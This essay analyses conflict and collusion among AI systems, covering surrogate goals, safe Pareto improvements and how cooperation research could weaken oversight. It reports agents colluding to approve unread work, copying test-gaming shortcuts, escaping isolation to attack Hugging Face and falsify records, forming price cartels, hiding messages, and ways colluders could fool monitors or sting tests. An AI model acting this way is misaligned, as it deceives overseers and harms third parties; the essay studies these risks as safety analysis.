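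Participation independence matters because if the other side's demands don't depend on whether you take part, taking part can't weaken your position. It holds automatically in the program games of DiGiovanni and colleagues, because everyone submits programs independently. The trouble in Chicken can still arise, since both players could have picked aggressive programs because they expected renegotiation.

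Foreknowledge independence would prevent that. It would also keep an SPI from causing wars with rivals who never use SPIs. Without it, an agent that demands 60% because it expects any conflict to be mild could end up in a real war with such a rival, when a demand for 50% might have led to a deal.

It is much harder to satisfy, however, because a developer would have to work out how its AI system would have bargained if nobody was going to use SPIs. The merchant faced the same difficulty with his caravans. DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, developers may have to give a system a surrogate goal before it makes any other decisions about bargaining. The system would then set its demands while it still had something to lose from threats against that goal.

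### Better than the default, but is it the best choice?

Even if an SPI improves on what the agents would have done by default, they may have other options that are better still. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs.

In DiGiovanni's restatement, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare telling the representatives to play the true game with telling them to play the modified game. The players prefer the second instruction however the representatives behave. But the players could give many other instructions. For example, once Bob knows that Alice will only burn her own money, he might prefer to tell his agent never to give in. The proof that a surrogate goal beats the default doesn't show that it beats this third option.

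One response is to adopt the surrogate goal before considering any other commitments, but a principal who can still give new instructions has no reason to stick to that order.

Another response is to look for a change that improves on every strategy, including those a player invents after hearing about SPIs. DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt this with renegotiation. A player can use any program as the default of a renegotiation program, so no strategy has to count as the normal one. If Bob would rather use a very stubborn program, he can add a second stage to that program too. This seems the better answer, but it relies on the assumptions about punishment and verification, and it doesn't stop players from choosing more stubborn defaults.

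### Losing the option

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without human help, but that the chance they won't is too high to ignore. He worries most about lock-out, where an early decision removes the option of using an SPI later, or the incentive to use one.

In the simplest case, a hasty commitment rules out a less harmful way to settle a conflict. If a system commits to demanding 60% of a resource and fighting if refused, with no exceptions, it can't later agree to settle the fight by lottery. It could have made the same demand but allowed a lottery after a clash, without giving anything up. This exception differs from a promise to back down, which a rival could exploit by demanding more.

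A sensible safety rule could also cause lock-out. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, to prevent misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when humans can't be consulted, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. Developers might reasonably see more risk, because the exception would apply only when nobody was there to check that the system was using it properly. A system that wanted to change its values would also have a reason to conclude that it couldn't reach anyone. The system could avoid much of this risk by asking for approval in advance, while the developers can still examine the proposed goal.

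It is harder to tell which early decisions would remove the incentive for SPIs, because the theory is unsettled. If SPIs turn out to be much less attractive once one side has committed, waiting too long to adopt one could be a mistake. If surrogate goals work only when they come before other bargaining decisions, a developer could ruin them by first training a system to be a tough negotiator. Developers have reasons to avoid early commitments in general, but they may have reasons to commit to an SPI early.

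The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to collect scenarios of this kind and, if possible, turn them into a short checklist that developers and AI systems could consult before making a commitment. DiGiovanni acknowledges that a checklist might not help much if the main danger is a general race to commit. Even if nobody rules out SPIs, a conflict might start before anyone has put one in place. The agenda focuses less on this problem, on the grounds that asking developers to keep SPIs possible is less controversial than asking them to start building them.

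## Could better coordination help AI systems collude against human oversight?

Many of the remedies for conflict would make AI systems better at dealing with one another, and this could backfire. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperation between AI systems, describes the abilities involved as dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The objection goes like this:

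1. To avoid conflict, AI systems with different principals need to communicate, trust and verify one another, and bind themselves to agreements.
2. The same abilities would help AI systems act together against the people who oversee them.
3. Some oversight relies on AI systems checking one another, and it fails if they cooperate.
4. Research that makes AI systems better at coordinating may therefore weaken oversight.

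Commitment can support threats as well as promises, and the Foundation gives other examples of abilities that can be used for good or harm. An AI system that can work out what others think and want can also use that knowledge to manipulate them. Punishment can uphold a useful norm or force someone to obey. The Foundation says the same of almost every ability to influence others, and warns that a misaligned system with such abilities would be much more dangerous than one without them.

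### Remedies that need no cooperation between AI systems

Preventing conflict doesn't always require all this. A developer can stop rewarding a system for harming its rivals, or train it not to make hasty commitments, without help from the rivals. Two developers can agree on compatible designs, in which case people do the coordinating. Bob can also give his agent a surrogate goal without asking Alice's agent to do anything.

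But these remedies are limited because they depend on the other side. A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent really has it, and the most convincing evidence might come from letting her own AI system inspect the agent. Token games and renegotiation programs need both sides to take part. A system that has learned to be patient can still meet a rival that has already committed to an impossible demand.

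### Why some oversight depends on AI systems not cooperating

People can't read everything that AI systems produce. A developer whose agents write thousands of pieces of software a day might have another AI system review each piece and send only the suspicious ones to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, and that people may then struggle to verify the oversight itself.

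Suppose one piece of software in a hundred is harmful, and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of those. Then one piece in a thousand is harmful and gets through. A second reviewer that is equally good, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would reduce this to one in ten thousand. But if both reviewers side with the author, one in a hundred gets through, the same as with no review. The developer may also be less careful because she thinks two reviewers have checked the software.

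Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion between AI systems could undermine several promising safety methods. In adversarial training, for example, one system may search for situations in which another misbehaves, so that developers can correct it. The method works badly if the first system deliberately searches less thoroughly than it could.

An overseer can try to discourage AI systems from colluding by rewarding any system that reports its partner. The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after this kind of situation, in which a prosecutor who wants two suspects to defect offers each a deal for testifying against the other. Competition authorities use a similar approach with cartels when they promise leniency to the first member that confesses. So a method that helps two players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma could also help two AI systems keep quiet about each other. The contracts that raised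 the models' scores so much in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues would do this if they fined whichever system reported the other.

### Reviewers that stop checking

Mutual checking can break down even if nobody tries to undermine it. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes an experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang of Stanford University and Georgia Tech. Pairs of AI agents did ten tasks in a row and judged each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. The pair earned points for verdicts that matched the truth, so a pair that followed the rule and rejected everything usually earned nothing.

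Across ten leading models, the agents colluded in 94% of the sequences, and 66% of all rounds ended with both agents breaking the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash usually openly agreed with its partner to accept everything. GPT-5.6 Luna more often joined in after its partner had broken the rule and earned the points. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agents usually each decided to ignore the rule without discussing it.

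The agents had done 85–94% of the tasks correctly, so most of the work they accepted was fine. They also couldn't earn points without breaking a rule. This makes the experiment weak evidence that AI systems want to deceive their overseers. But a supervisor who saw only the verdicts would have believed that someone had read the logs.

In later work with the same setup, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) changed the circumstances of pairs that had already begun to collude. Telling the agents that the rewards had stopped didn't reliably end the collusion. When one agent was replaced, the remaining one kept accepting unverified work. The replacement didn't join in without a reward, but with one, collusion started again, even when the replacement was a different model. Erasing the agents' memories always ended the collusion, as did repairing the channel so that they could follow the rule. After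 the repair, they rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents.

Training also helps. *PROVE* (2026) describes a method that rewards agents at each turn for following the checking rule. It cut the collusion rate from 65.0% to 1.0% with no detectable change in task performance, and the improvement carried over to a reworded rule and to partners that hadn't been trained this way. This suggests that developers can make a system much less inclined to collude without making it worse at its work. It doesn't show that the same training would work on agents that were trying to hide their collusion, or that trained agents would remain as good at making peace with a rival.

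### Is collusion just cooperation that people dislike?

Hammond and colleagues count any unwanted cooperation between AI systems as collusion. They acknowledge that the word usually means something narrower, secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often against a law or rule. But the narrower meaning may not fit AI systems, because a simple trading program may not intend anything, existing laws may not cover what AI systems do, and AI systems can coordinate without anything we would recognise as a conversation. The Cooperative AI Foundation sees no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion. If there is none, developers can't teach AI systems to cooperate without also teaching them to collude.

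One proposal is to distinguish collusion from cooperation by whether the agents would willingly tell an outsider what they are doing. This test is useful in practice because people still have more power than AI systems, so a plot against them will usually fail unless it is secret. Overseers can also look for concealment without first deciding whose interests count.

But secrecy does not determine whether an agreement is harmful. The oil-exporting countries in OPEC announce their production cuts publicly, and drivers still pay more for petrol. Two companies might tell their AI negotiators to keep merger talks confidential, and the people overseeing those systems would have no reason to object.

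It seems better to ask whether the cooperation goes against the people the systems serve or the people who oversee them. Their approval doesn't settle this, since people can approve of things that harm them. But the answer can depend on which people we mean. A price cartel run by AI shopkeepers might be good for the shops' owners and bad for their customers.

Even an agreement that stops AI agents from fighting can go against what their users asked for. The business publication Inc. Russia describes experiments in which the AI company Anthropic had agents with incompatible instructions share a workspace. The agents often sabotaged one another, but sometimes three of them agreed to hold a tournament and promised in advance to give way if they lost, even if that meant departing from their users' instructions. A user might be grateful to avoid the sabotage, or might think the agent had no right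 to stake the task on a tournament. In a few cases, an agent also proposed a scoring rule that looked neutral but favoured itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence on unauthorised coordination comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had set tens of thousands of agents to work on separate tasks, many of which were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

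These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test, so that the agents could pass tasks they couldn't solve. Many of the agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never included.

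The agents organised themselves quickly. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. The agents asked each other to hold off on risky actions and gave each other the right to veto proposals, which sometimes restrained them. For example, one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulative. At other times the system failed, as when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

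Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results might help the others. The investigators saw very little explicit trading of favours and noticed no free-riding. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote in its reasoning: "peers doing it. We should continue."

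The agents showed little sign of hiding from people. They tampered with some of their own records, but their stated aim was to fool the automated scoring. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. If collusion has to be secret, most of what these agents did wasn't collusion. But they did act against the interests of OpenAI, which had meant to keep them apart, and of Hugging Face.

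The investigation itself depended on AI oversight, because the three investigators had far too much material to read. They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have caught them.

In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described another case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI agents shared answers to their tasks in about 18,000 posts on a public website.

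### Communication

Rivals that can't communicate may fight because neither knows how strong or determined the other is, but communication also helps colluders. METR's investigators believe that the agents in the Hugging Face incident achieved things together that a similarly capable agent could not have achieved alone, even with much more time.

AI agents can also copy each other's rule-breaking. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) covers experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which AI agents had to write software that would pass a faulty test. They could report the fault but were not allowed to get around it. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rules after seeing that a colleague had taken a shortcut and passed, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only legitimate work. The agents had made no agreement, so it's debatable whether this was collusion,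 but an overseer who relied on them would have had the same problem as if they had colluded. The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

But less communication isn't always safer. Vaid planted one violation in networks of 256 agents, and the share of agents breaking the rules rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds. Warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread. In Cahyono's experiment, the agents colluded partly because their communication was too limited, and they stopped once they could exchange the full evidence.

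People can read messages written in ordinary language, at least if there aren't too many, but the messages may contain hidden meanings. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed secret messages to another model without detection 26% of the time, while the older GPT-2 couldn't do it. The models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. An overseer could reword each message before delivering it, which keeps the plain meaning but may destroy the hidden one. Some hidden patterns survive rewording, though, so this might not be enough.

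Overseers can also check for collusion by examining the models' internal activity. In a study covered by Mediafax's *Studiu Oxford*, one AI agent counted cards at blackjack and told another how much to bet through harmless-sounding remarks about the dealer. A system that read only the conversation didn't reliably detect this. Methods that examined internal activity did much better, and in some tests they separated colluding agents from innocent ones perfectly. Their performance on new kinds of collusion varied. The researchers also needed access to both agents, which would be hard to get if the agents belonged to rival companies.

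### Credible commitment

Credible commitments let rivals keep a peace agreement that each would otherwise be tempted to break, and cartels need them for the same reason. In an Andon Labs simulation described by Inc. Russia, three AI models ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs and broke 11 agreements. It also threatened price wars against competitors that refused to charge the prices it wanted.

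The models knew they were in a simulation, and six runs aren't enough to compare the models reliably. But the example shows how a lack of trust can protect outsiders. If the models had been able to bind themselves to a price of $2.15, customers would have paid more. The threats of a price war might also have been more effective.

Human conspirators also have trouble holding each other to a deal, partly because no court will enforce an agreement to break the law. AI systems that can read each other's code might not need a court. Two systems that check each other's work could each run a program that stays silent about the other only if the other's program does the same. This is the strongest part of the objection, because much of the research on program games assumes that agents can make a deal binding without outside help.

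People could respond to this risk by insisting on seeing the commitments AI systems make. Two governments whose AI systems negotiate a treaty will want to read it anyway, so they lose little by requiring their systems to record every commitment in a register that overseers can inspect. AI systems that made a pact against their overseers would have to keep it out of the register. Hammond and colleagues suggest further research on limiting AI systems' power to make commitments and on keeping humans in the loop.

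A register doesn't help much if the systems can make other commitments that nobody records, since colluders only have to convince each other. People may also misunderstand the recorded commitments. A clause that obliges two systems to protect each other from interference might look like a defence against hackers, but it could also oblige them to resist being switched off. And if overseers can cancel commitments they dislike, rivals have less reason to rely on those commitments.

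### Mutual inspection

If two rivals can look inside each other, they can check claims about military strength and confirm that a promise of peace is sincere. Two colluders could use the same access to check that neither plans to report the other, which would make it harder for overseers to set traps. For example, a developer could test an AI system the way undercover police test suspects, by having another system propose that they collude. The test fails if the system can inspect its partner and see that the offer isn't genuine.

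Unlike the other abilities, inspection could also directly help the overseers. A method that lets one AI system verify another's goals might let people do the same, which would make it useful for oversight even if rivals never used it. The study of blackjack agents offers some support for this, since the researchers detected collusion by examining the models' internal activity.

Who can use the method determines whether the overseers gain more from it than the colluders. People currently control access to a model's internal workings, so they could keep that access to themselves and share only the results a negotiation requires. But if only AI systems can carry out or interpret the inspection, people will again have to trust one AI system's report about another.

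### Copies that reason alike

An AI system may often deal with a copy of itself. Some decision theorists think it should treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. Suppose two copies play the game of Chicken described earlier. If each expects the other to do whatever it does, each expects −9 from Daring and 3 from Swerving, so both Swerve. Hammond and colleagues note that such reasoning could lead similar agents to avoid aggression.

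Better coordination could also lead AI systems to protect each other from an overseer. Suppose two copies of a system each get 2 points if both stay silent about the other's misconduct and 1 if both report it, while a copy that reports alone gets 3. A copy that ignores their similarity will report, but one that expects the other to make the same choice will stay silent. The copies can do this without exchanging messages, signing a contract or inspecting each other, so an overseer has nothing to intercept.

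This matters for oversight because a reviewer may well be a copy of the system it reviews. AI systems with different principals are less likely to be copies, unless both principals use the same company's model, so this kind of reasoning may do more to help systems collude than to prevent conflict. The reasoning also depends less on what researchers do, because companies create the similarity by running many copies of one model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of a single OpenAI model, and they often understood each other's very short messages immediately. METR's investigators suggest this may be because the agents were so similar and had similar tasks. The pairs of Claude agents that separately decided to ignore the checking rule might be another example, though they may have reached the same conclusion without thinking about each other.

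Developers could at least put copies of a model in the same situation thousands of times and see how often they report misconduct, although the model might behave differently if it recognises a test. They could also use a different company's model as the reviewer, but Cahyono's results suggest that this isn't enough if the reward for colluding remains.

### Would AI systems learn to coordinate anyway?

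None of these experiments and incidents seems to have depended on research into surrogate goals, program games or safe Pareto improvements. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident signed their messages to prove who had sent them, but they used a standard cryptographic method. Even quite simple programs may learn to coordinate. German petrol stations began to adopt automatic pricing widely in 2017, and a study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that this raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

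Training for teamwork may have contributed more. METR's investigators report that, according to one researcher, the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why they took requests from each other so readily, though the investigators didn't examine it. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents that work well in teams, and they will probably continue whether or not anyone studies how to prevent wars between AI systems.

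AI systems may also get better at settling disputes as they become more capable. In Anthropic's experiments, agents running its newer model Mythos 5 ended 98% of their conflicts with a truce, while agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly used force. So research on cooperation might add little to the ability to collude that more capable systems will have anyway.

If AI systems learn to coordinate by themselves, however, they may not need help to avoid conflict either, which would weaken the case for the research. Its defenders have to argue that it provides something AI systems won't learn in time, and that this would be of little use for collusion. That seems plausible for tests of hasty commitments or for surrogate goals, but much less so for general methods that let AI systems make binding agreements.

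The agents in the Hugging Face incident mostly had the same goals, so they had little need for binding agreements. AI systems that could gain by reporting each other would need them much more, and the vending-machine cartels suggest that today's models are still bad at keeping such agreements. Research on credible commitment could therefore help AI systems with the hardest part of colluding, which is keeping their agreements, even if they can already do the rest.

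The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends considering the order in which technologies arrive, an approach called differential technology development. For example, fewer people would have died in road accidents if seat belts had come before fast cars. Similarly, researchers could work first on detecting collusion and on remedies that need no cooperation between AI systems, and postpone general tools for binding agreements. On its *Collusion* page, the foundation invites proposals on detection and prevention, and on how conditions such as the similarity of agents make collusion easier or harder.

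The Foundation admits that nobody yet knows the right order for research on cooperation. It advises researchers to be cautious and to consult colleagues who work on safety before starting or publishing anything risky, since they often can't undo the decision. But postponing the tools for binding agreements is also risky, because renegotiation programs need them and the first systems capable of a ruinous conflict might arrive before the tools do.

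## Does this research reduce expected suffering on balance?

If work on preventing conflict between AI systems also helps those systems collude against the people who oversee them, it could prevent suffering in some futures and cause it in others. Whether it does more good than harm depends partly on how bad each kind of future would be. People who prioritize reducing suffering may judge that differently from people who mainly fear human extinction.

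### Four outcomes

Suppose that AI systems either get into a destructive conflict or don't, and that people either keep control of them or don't.

| | People keep oversight | People lose oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **No conflict** | The systems settle disputes peacefully, and people can correct them | The systems settle disputes peacefully, and nobody can correct them |
| **Conflict** | Systems that obey different principals carry out threats or fight a war | The systems carry out threats or fight a war, and nobody can stop them |

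Someone who mainly fears extinction will probably prefer both outcomes on the left to both on the right, as long as humanity survives the conflict. If everyone dies once people lose control, this person will care much less whether the AI systems then fight each other.

Someone who gives priority to suffering might instead prefer both outcomes in the top row to both in the bottom row. Obedient systems can still carry out threats against sentient beings, perhaps on their principals' orders. Systems that took control and kept the peace might cause much less suffering. MichaelStJules (2021) points out in the forum question *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* that an AI system that had taken over might have little interest in suffering. If no remaining agents cared about suffering, the system would also have nobody to threaten with it.

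This reasoning fits a single dominant system best. If several systems seized control together, they would still have to divide what they had seized, with no government above them to enforce the division. The AI shopkeepers kept breaking their own price cartels, which suggests that these systems might break their agreement too. A peaceful takeover could then turn into a war without oversight, which almost anyone would rank as the worst outcome.

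Oversight also matters for suffering unrelated to conflict. If AI systems ran their economy on digital minds that suffered, people who were still in charge could notice and stop it. But they might choose not to, and a human civilisation could spread a great deal of suffering by itself. So it isn't obvious how a suffering-focused person should rank the two outcomes in the top row. The clearer difference is that this person may consider a war between obedient AIs worse than peace between disobedient ones, while someone who fears extinction will usually think the opposite.

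### The break-even condition

We can write the trade-off as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability of conflict and *K* the expected suffering if it happens. Let *q* be the probability that AI systems successfully collude against their overseers and *C* the expected suffering if they do. Both *K* and *C* count only suffering beyond what the peaceful outcome with oversight would contain. Without the research, the expected suffering from these two sources is

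*pK* + *qC*.

Suppose the research lowers the probability of conflict by *a* and raises the probability of successful collusion by *b*. Expected suffering is then

(*p* − *a*)*K* + (*q* + *b*)*C*.

The difference is *bC* − *aK*, so the research reduces expected suffering only if

*aK* > *bC*.

This research reduces expected suffering on balance if the fall in the probability of conflict, multiplied by the expected suffering from conflict, exceeds the rise in the probability of successful collusion, multiplied by the expected suffering from collusion. If conflict would cause ten times as much expected suffering as collusion, the research breaks even when it raises the probability of successful collusion by ten percentage points for every point it takes off the probability of conflict.

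The next table uses invented numbers. It keeps the earlier figure of 1,000,000 units for an executed threat and treats conflict as the execution of such a threat. A negative result means less expected suffering.

| | Fall in chance of conflict | Rise in chance of collusion | Suffering from conflict | Suffering from collusion | Change in expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | −500 |
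| Research helps colluders more | 0.1 points | 2 points | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | +1,000 |
| Collusion is worse than expected | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | +1,000 |
| Research does little about conflict | 0.02 points | 0.5 points | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | +300 |
| Conflict is worse than expected | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | −9,500 |
| Research doesn't help colluders | 0.1 points | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | −1,000 |

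Modest changes to the inputs can change whether the research is beneficial on balance. In the starting case, it does more harm than good if it raises the probability of successful collusion by more than one percentage point, and nobody can measure such a probability to within a point. The last row is the most useful for choosing projects, because a project that gives colluders no help can be assessed without estimating *C*.

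Someone who values flourishing as much as suffering can accept the starting numbers and reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose half of all successful collusions deprive humanity of a future worth 1,000,000 units. The average harm from collusion then rises from 100,000 to 600,000 units, and the research causes 3,000 units of expected harm while preventing 1,000.

On the strictest suffering-focused view, *C* could even be negative, if a peaceful takeover left less suffering than human rule would have. Successful collusion would then count as a benefit in the sum. That would be a poor reason to welcome collusion, because nobody knows the sign of *C* with any confidence, people probably couldn't reverse a takeover, and everyone else would have good grounds to resist anyone who acted on such a sum.

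The inequality also assumes that the research changes only probabilities. Surrogate goals and many other safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) mostly work by making conflict less severe, which lowers *K*. If the chance of an executed threat stays at 0.5% and its severity falls from 1,000,000 to 800,000, expected suffering falls by 1,000 units. But milder conflict can tempt both sides to demand more. If that raised the chance to 0.7%, expected suffering would rise from 5,000 units to 5,600, and the research would have backfired even without collusion.

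### Other ways to do harm

If *H* is the expected suffering from all side effects other than collusion, the research reduces expected suffering on balance only if *aK* > *bC* + *H*.

**It could weaken one side's position.** The developers most likely to train their systems to avoid conflict are probably those who care most about its consequences. If training makes their systems concede more, resources go to rivals who care less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival uses its extra share in ways that cause 10,000 units of suffering. The expected harm is then 1,000 units, enough to cancel the benefit in the table. SPIs that keep demands unchanged are supposed to avoid this.

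Research can also draw attention to threats. Researchers have to explain what makes a threat effective in order to explain how to protect a target, and a threatener can read the same paper. AI systems might learn from it too. DiGiovanni suggests that companies put good material about SPIs into training data, but such material will often describe the threats that SPIs are meant to make harmless. General discussions probably give away little, since kidnappers and blackmailers already make effective threats without game theory. Details about which kinds of suffering are easy to cause, and who would give up the most to prevent them, seem much more dangerous.

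Warnings against hasty commitments could delay useful ones. Two AI systems that both want peace may need to commit to not attacking first. If developers have taught one of them to distrust every irreversible step, it might hesitate to commit until the other attacks for fear of being attacked.

Training can change behaviour it was not meant to affect. In the experiment on surrogate goals, the fine-tuned model's choices changed by about 9% in situations that involved no threats. A change of that size in a system that manages a country's defences could matter more than the failure the training was meant to fix, especially if nobody tested for it.

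### CLR's precautions

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tries to limit these harms mainly by keeping its aims modest. In its 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni proposes to look for mistakes that would count as mistakes under any view of how hard a model should bargain. For example, a model might read a definition of SPIs and then misclassify an obvious case, or it might reject an SPI because it misunderstands the other party's incentives. A model can also have legitimate reasons to reject an SPI, and the tests aren't meant to count those refusals as failures.

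CLR would share its examples with safety teams at AI companies and help them design any response. It also plans to explain to the companies' technical staff why they should keep SPIs possible. At this stage it doesn't intend to push for expensive or far-reaching changes to training.

CLR is separately developing a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can do research on SPIs. The tasks include finding errors in unpublished results, proving theorems and distinguishing important objections from merely plausible ones. A company that trained its models on these tasks might improve their general abstract reasoning, which has both good and harmful uses. CLR therefore plans by default to use the benchmark internally and not to offer it to companies as a training target.

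DiGiovanni is less worried that a misaligned AI assistant would sabotage the research, because SPIs are designed to benefit every party and a misaligned system has no clear reason to prevent them. This seems right about sabotage, but a system that expected to collude later could have a reason to steer researchers towards better tools for binding agreements, and it could do this while giving them good results.

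These precautions seem sensible but incomplete, because they address training and general reasoning ability but do much less about colluders who learn from published theory. DiGiovanni also says CLR needs to think more about how to reduce the risk of backfiring.

### Choosing what to speed up

CLR describes its aim as differential progress on cooperative commitments. It hopes that AI systems will get better at making commitments that prevent conflict faster than they get better at locking in demands. Choosing research with this aim means comparing what a project would speed up with what would happen anyway.

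This changes how we should read *a* and *b* in the break-even condition. If companies will build tools for binding agreements within five years for commercial reasons, a researcher who builds them in three is responsible only for the effects of having the tools earlier. Having them earlier might prevent a war in the fourth year, but it might also help AI systems collude before anyone can reliably detect collusion.

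The rule is hard to apply because the dangers lie in the future. As the Cooperative AI Foundation notes, it might have been difficult to see the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents. Researchers who try to build safety measures first may guard against a danger that never arises, or may not recognise that their own project advances a dangerous capability.

### When the expected effect has no definite sign

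All these comparisons require probabilities that nobody can estimate well. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks when this kind of ignorance should trouble us.

Any action has countless effects we can't foresee. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive and so the rest of history. One of those children might become a murderous dictator. Greaves argues that this possibility needn't affect your decision, because every story in which helping her leads to a dictator has an equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping her does. You should consider the two equally likely, so they cancel out in your estimate even though the actual effects won't.

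In other cases there is no such symmetry. Greaves calls this problem complex cluelessness. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one action would have much better unforeseeable consequences, some reasons to think the other would, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect the size of the population for generations. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we have no reason to assume that they balance exactly.

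Research on AI conflict seems to fit this description. Bargaining theory gives reasons to expect fewer executed threats, while the reasons to expect more collusion come from quite different evidence about how AI systems behave when they check one another.

Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should have imprecise credences. A credence is a degree of belief, and an imprecise one is represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single number. In the invented example, suppose we can say only that the research would lower the chance of conflict by 0.02 to 0.2 percentage points and raise the chance of collusion by 0.1 to 2 percentage points, and that collusion would cause between 50,000 and 400,000 units of suffering. The benefit is then between 200 and 2,000 units and the harm between 50 and 8,000. The research might do anything from reducing expected suffering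 by 1,950 units to increasing it by 7,800.

This isn't the same as a tie. If doing the research were exactly as good as not doing it, a variant that prevented another 100 units of suffering would clearly be better than doing nothing. But with these ranges, that variant's expected effect still runs from a reduction of 2,050 units to an increase of 7,700, so it has no definite sign either.

Greaves compares three rules for deciding what is permissible in such a case:

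- An action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability function in the set. Both doing the research and leaving it undone are then permissible.
- An action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any function in the set. Neither choice is then permissible.
- If the functions disagree, there is no fact about whether the action is permissible.

The first rule makes the choice seem as harmless as picking between two identical options. The second makes every choice wrong, but gives no more guidance than the first. Greaves tentatively finds that the third rule offers the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, since under it we have to act while it is unsettled whether our action is permissible. She also takes seriously the sceptical view that a rational person should settle on precise probabilities and follow them, in which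 case these decisions pose no special problem.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we shouldn't claim that any strategy has better overall consequences than another, because we can't even imagine many of the futures that our actions might affect. As one illustration, he supposes that research on keeping AI systems under control makes a takeover by rogue AI two percentage points less likely, and that half of the shifted probability goes to a future run by benevolent humans. If that future is worth 2 on his scale and the rogue AI's is worth 0.7, the research's net effect is slightly positive. If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because they make bad choices when they settle space, the net effect is negative. He considers both 2 and 0.2 reasonable guesses.

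Less than a year later, DiGiovanni wrote the agenda in which he calls work on SPIs promising. The two positions needn't conflict, because he allows that we can have reasons to act other than the total consequences for everyone. But if his argument is right, nobody can justify this research just by claiming that it reduces expected suffering across all possible futures.

### Replies to cluelessness

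One reply is to look for robust projects, meaning ones that help under a wide range of assumptions. SPIs are good candidates. However, DiGiovanni points out that even if a goal is robustly good, our attempt to reach it may have other effects or backfire. For example, it would clearly be better if threateners burned their own money instead of hurting people, but it is less clear that publishing a paper on surrogate goals makes this more likely on balance.

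*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a response to DiGiovanni, proposes comparing the worst case of each option rather than requiring one option to win under every assumption. This rule should appeal to people who are most concerned about the worst futures. But it produces a tie in the paper's own example of whether to pause AI development, and it may do so here. Research only makes executed threats less likely, so the very worst future remains possible whether or not anyone does the research. If we compare the worst *expected* result of each option instead, we again have to argue about the ranges.

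Another reply appeals to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until we know more. Suppose a project is equally likely to reduce expected suffering by 500 units or to increase it by 1,000. Going ahead now would add 250 units on average. If the researchers could wait until they knew which was true and go ahead only in the good case, they would remove 250 units on average. Even with a one-in-five chance that waiting would make them too late, they would remove 200.

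This supports both CLR's focus on not locking out SPIs and delaying irreversible publications. But the calculation assumes that waiting will reveal the answer, and it uses a precise 50% that someone clueless about the answer wouldn't accept. Keeping an option open for our successors helps only if they use it well. They might not share our values, or the conflict might start before they have decided.

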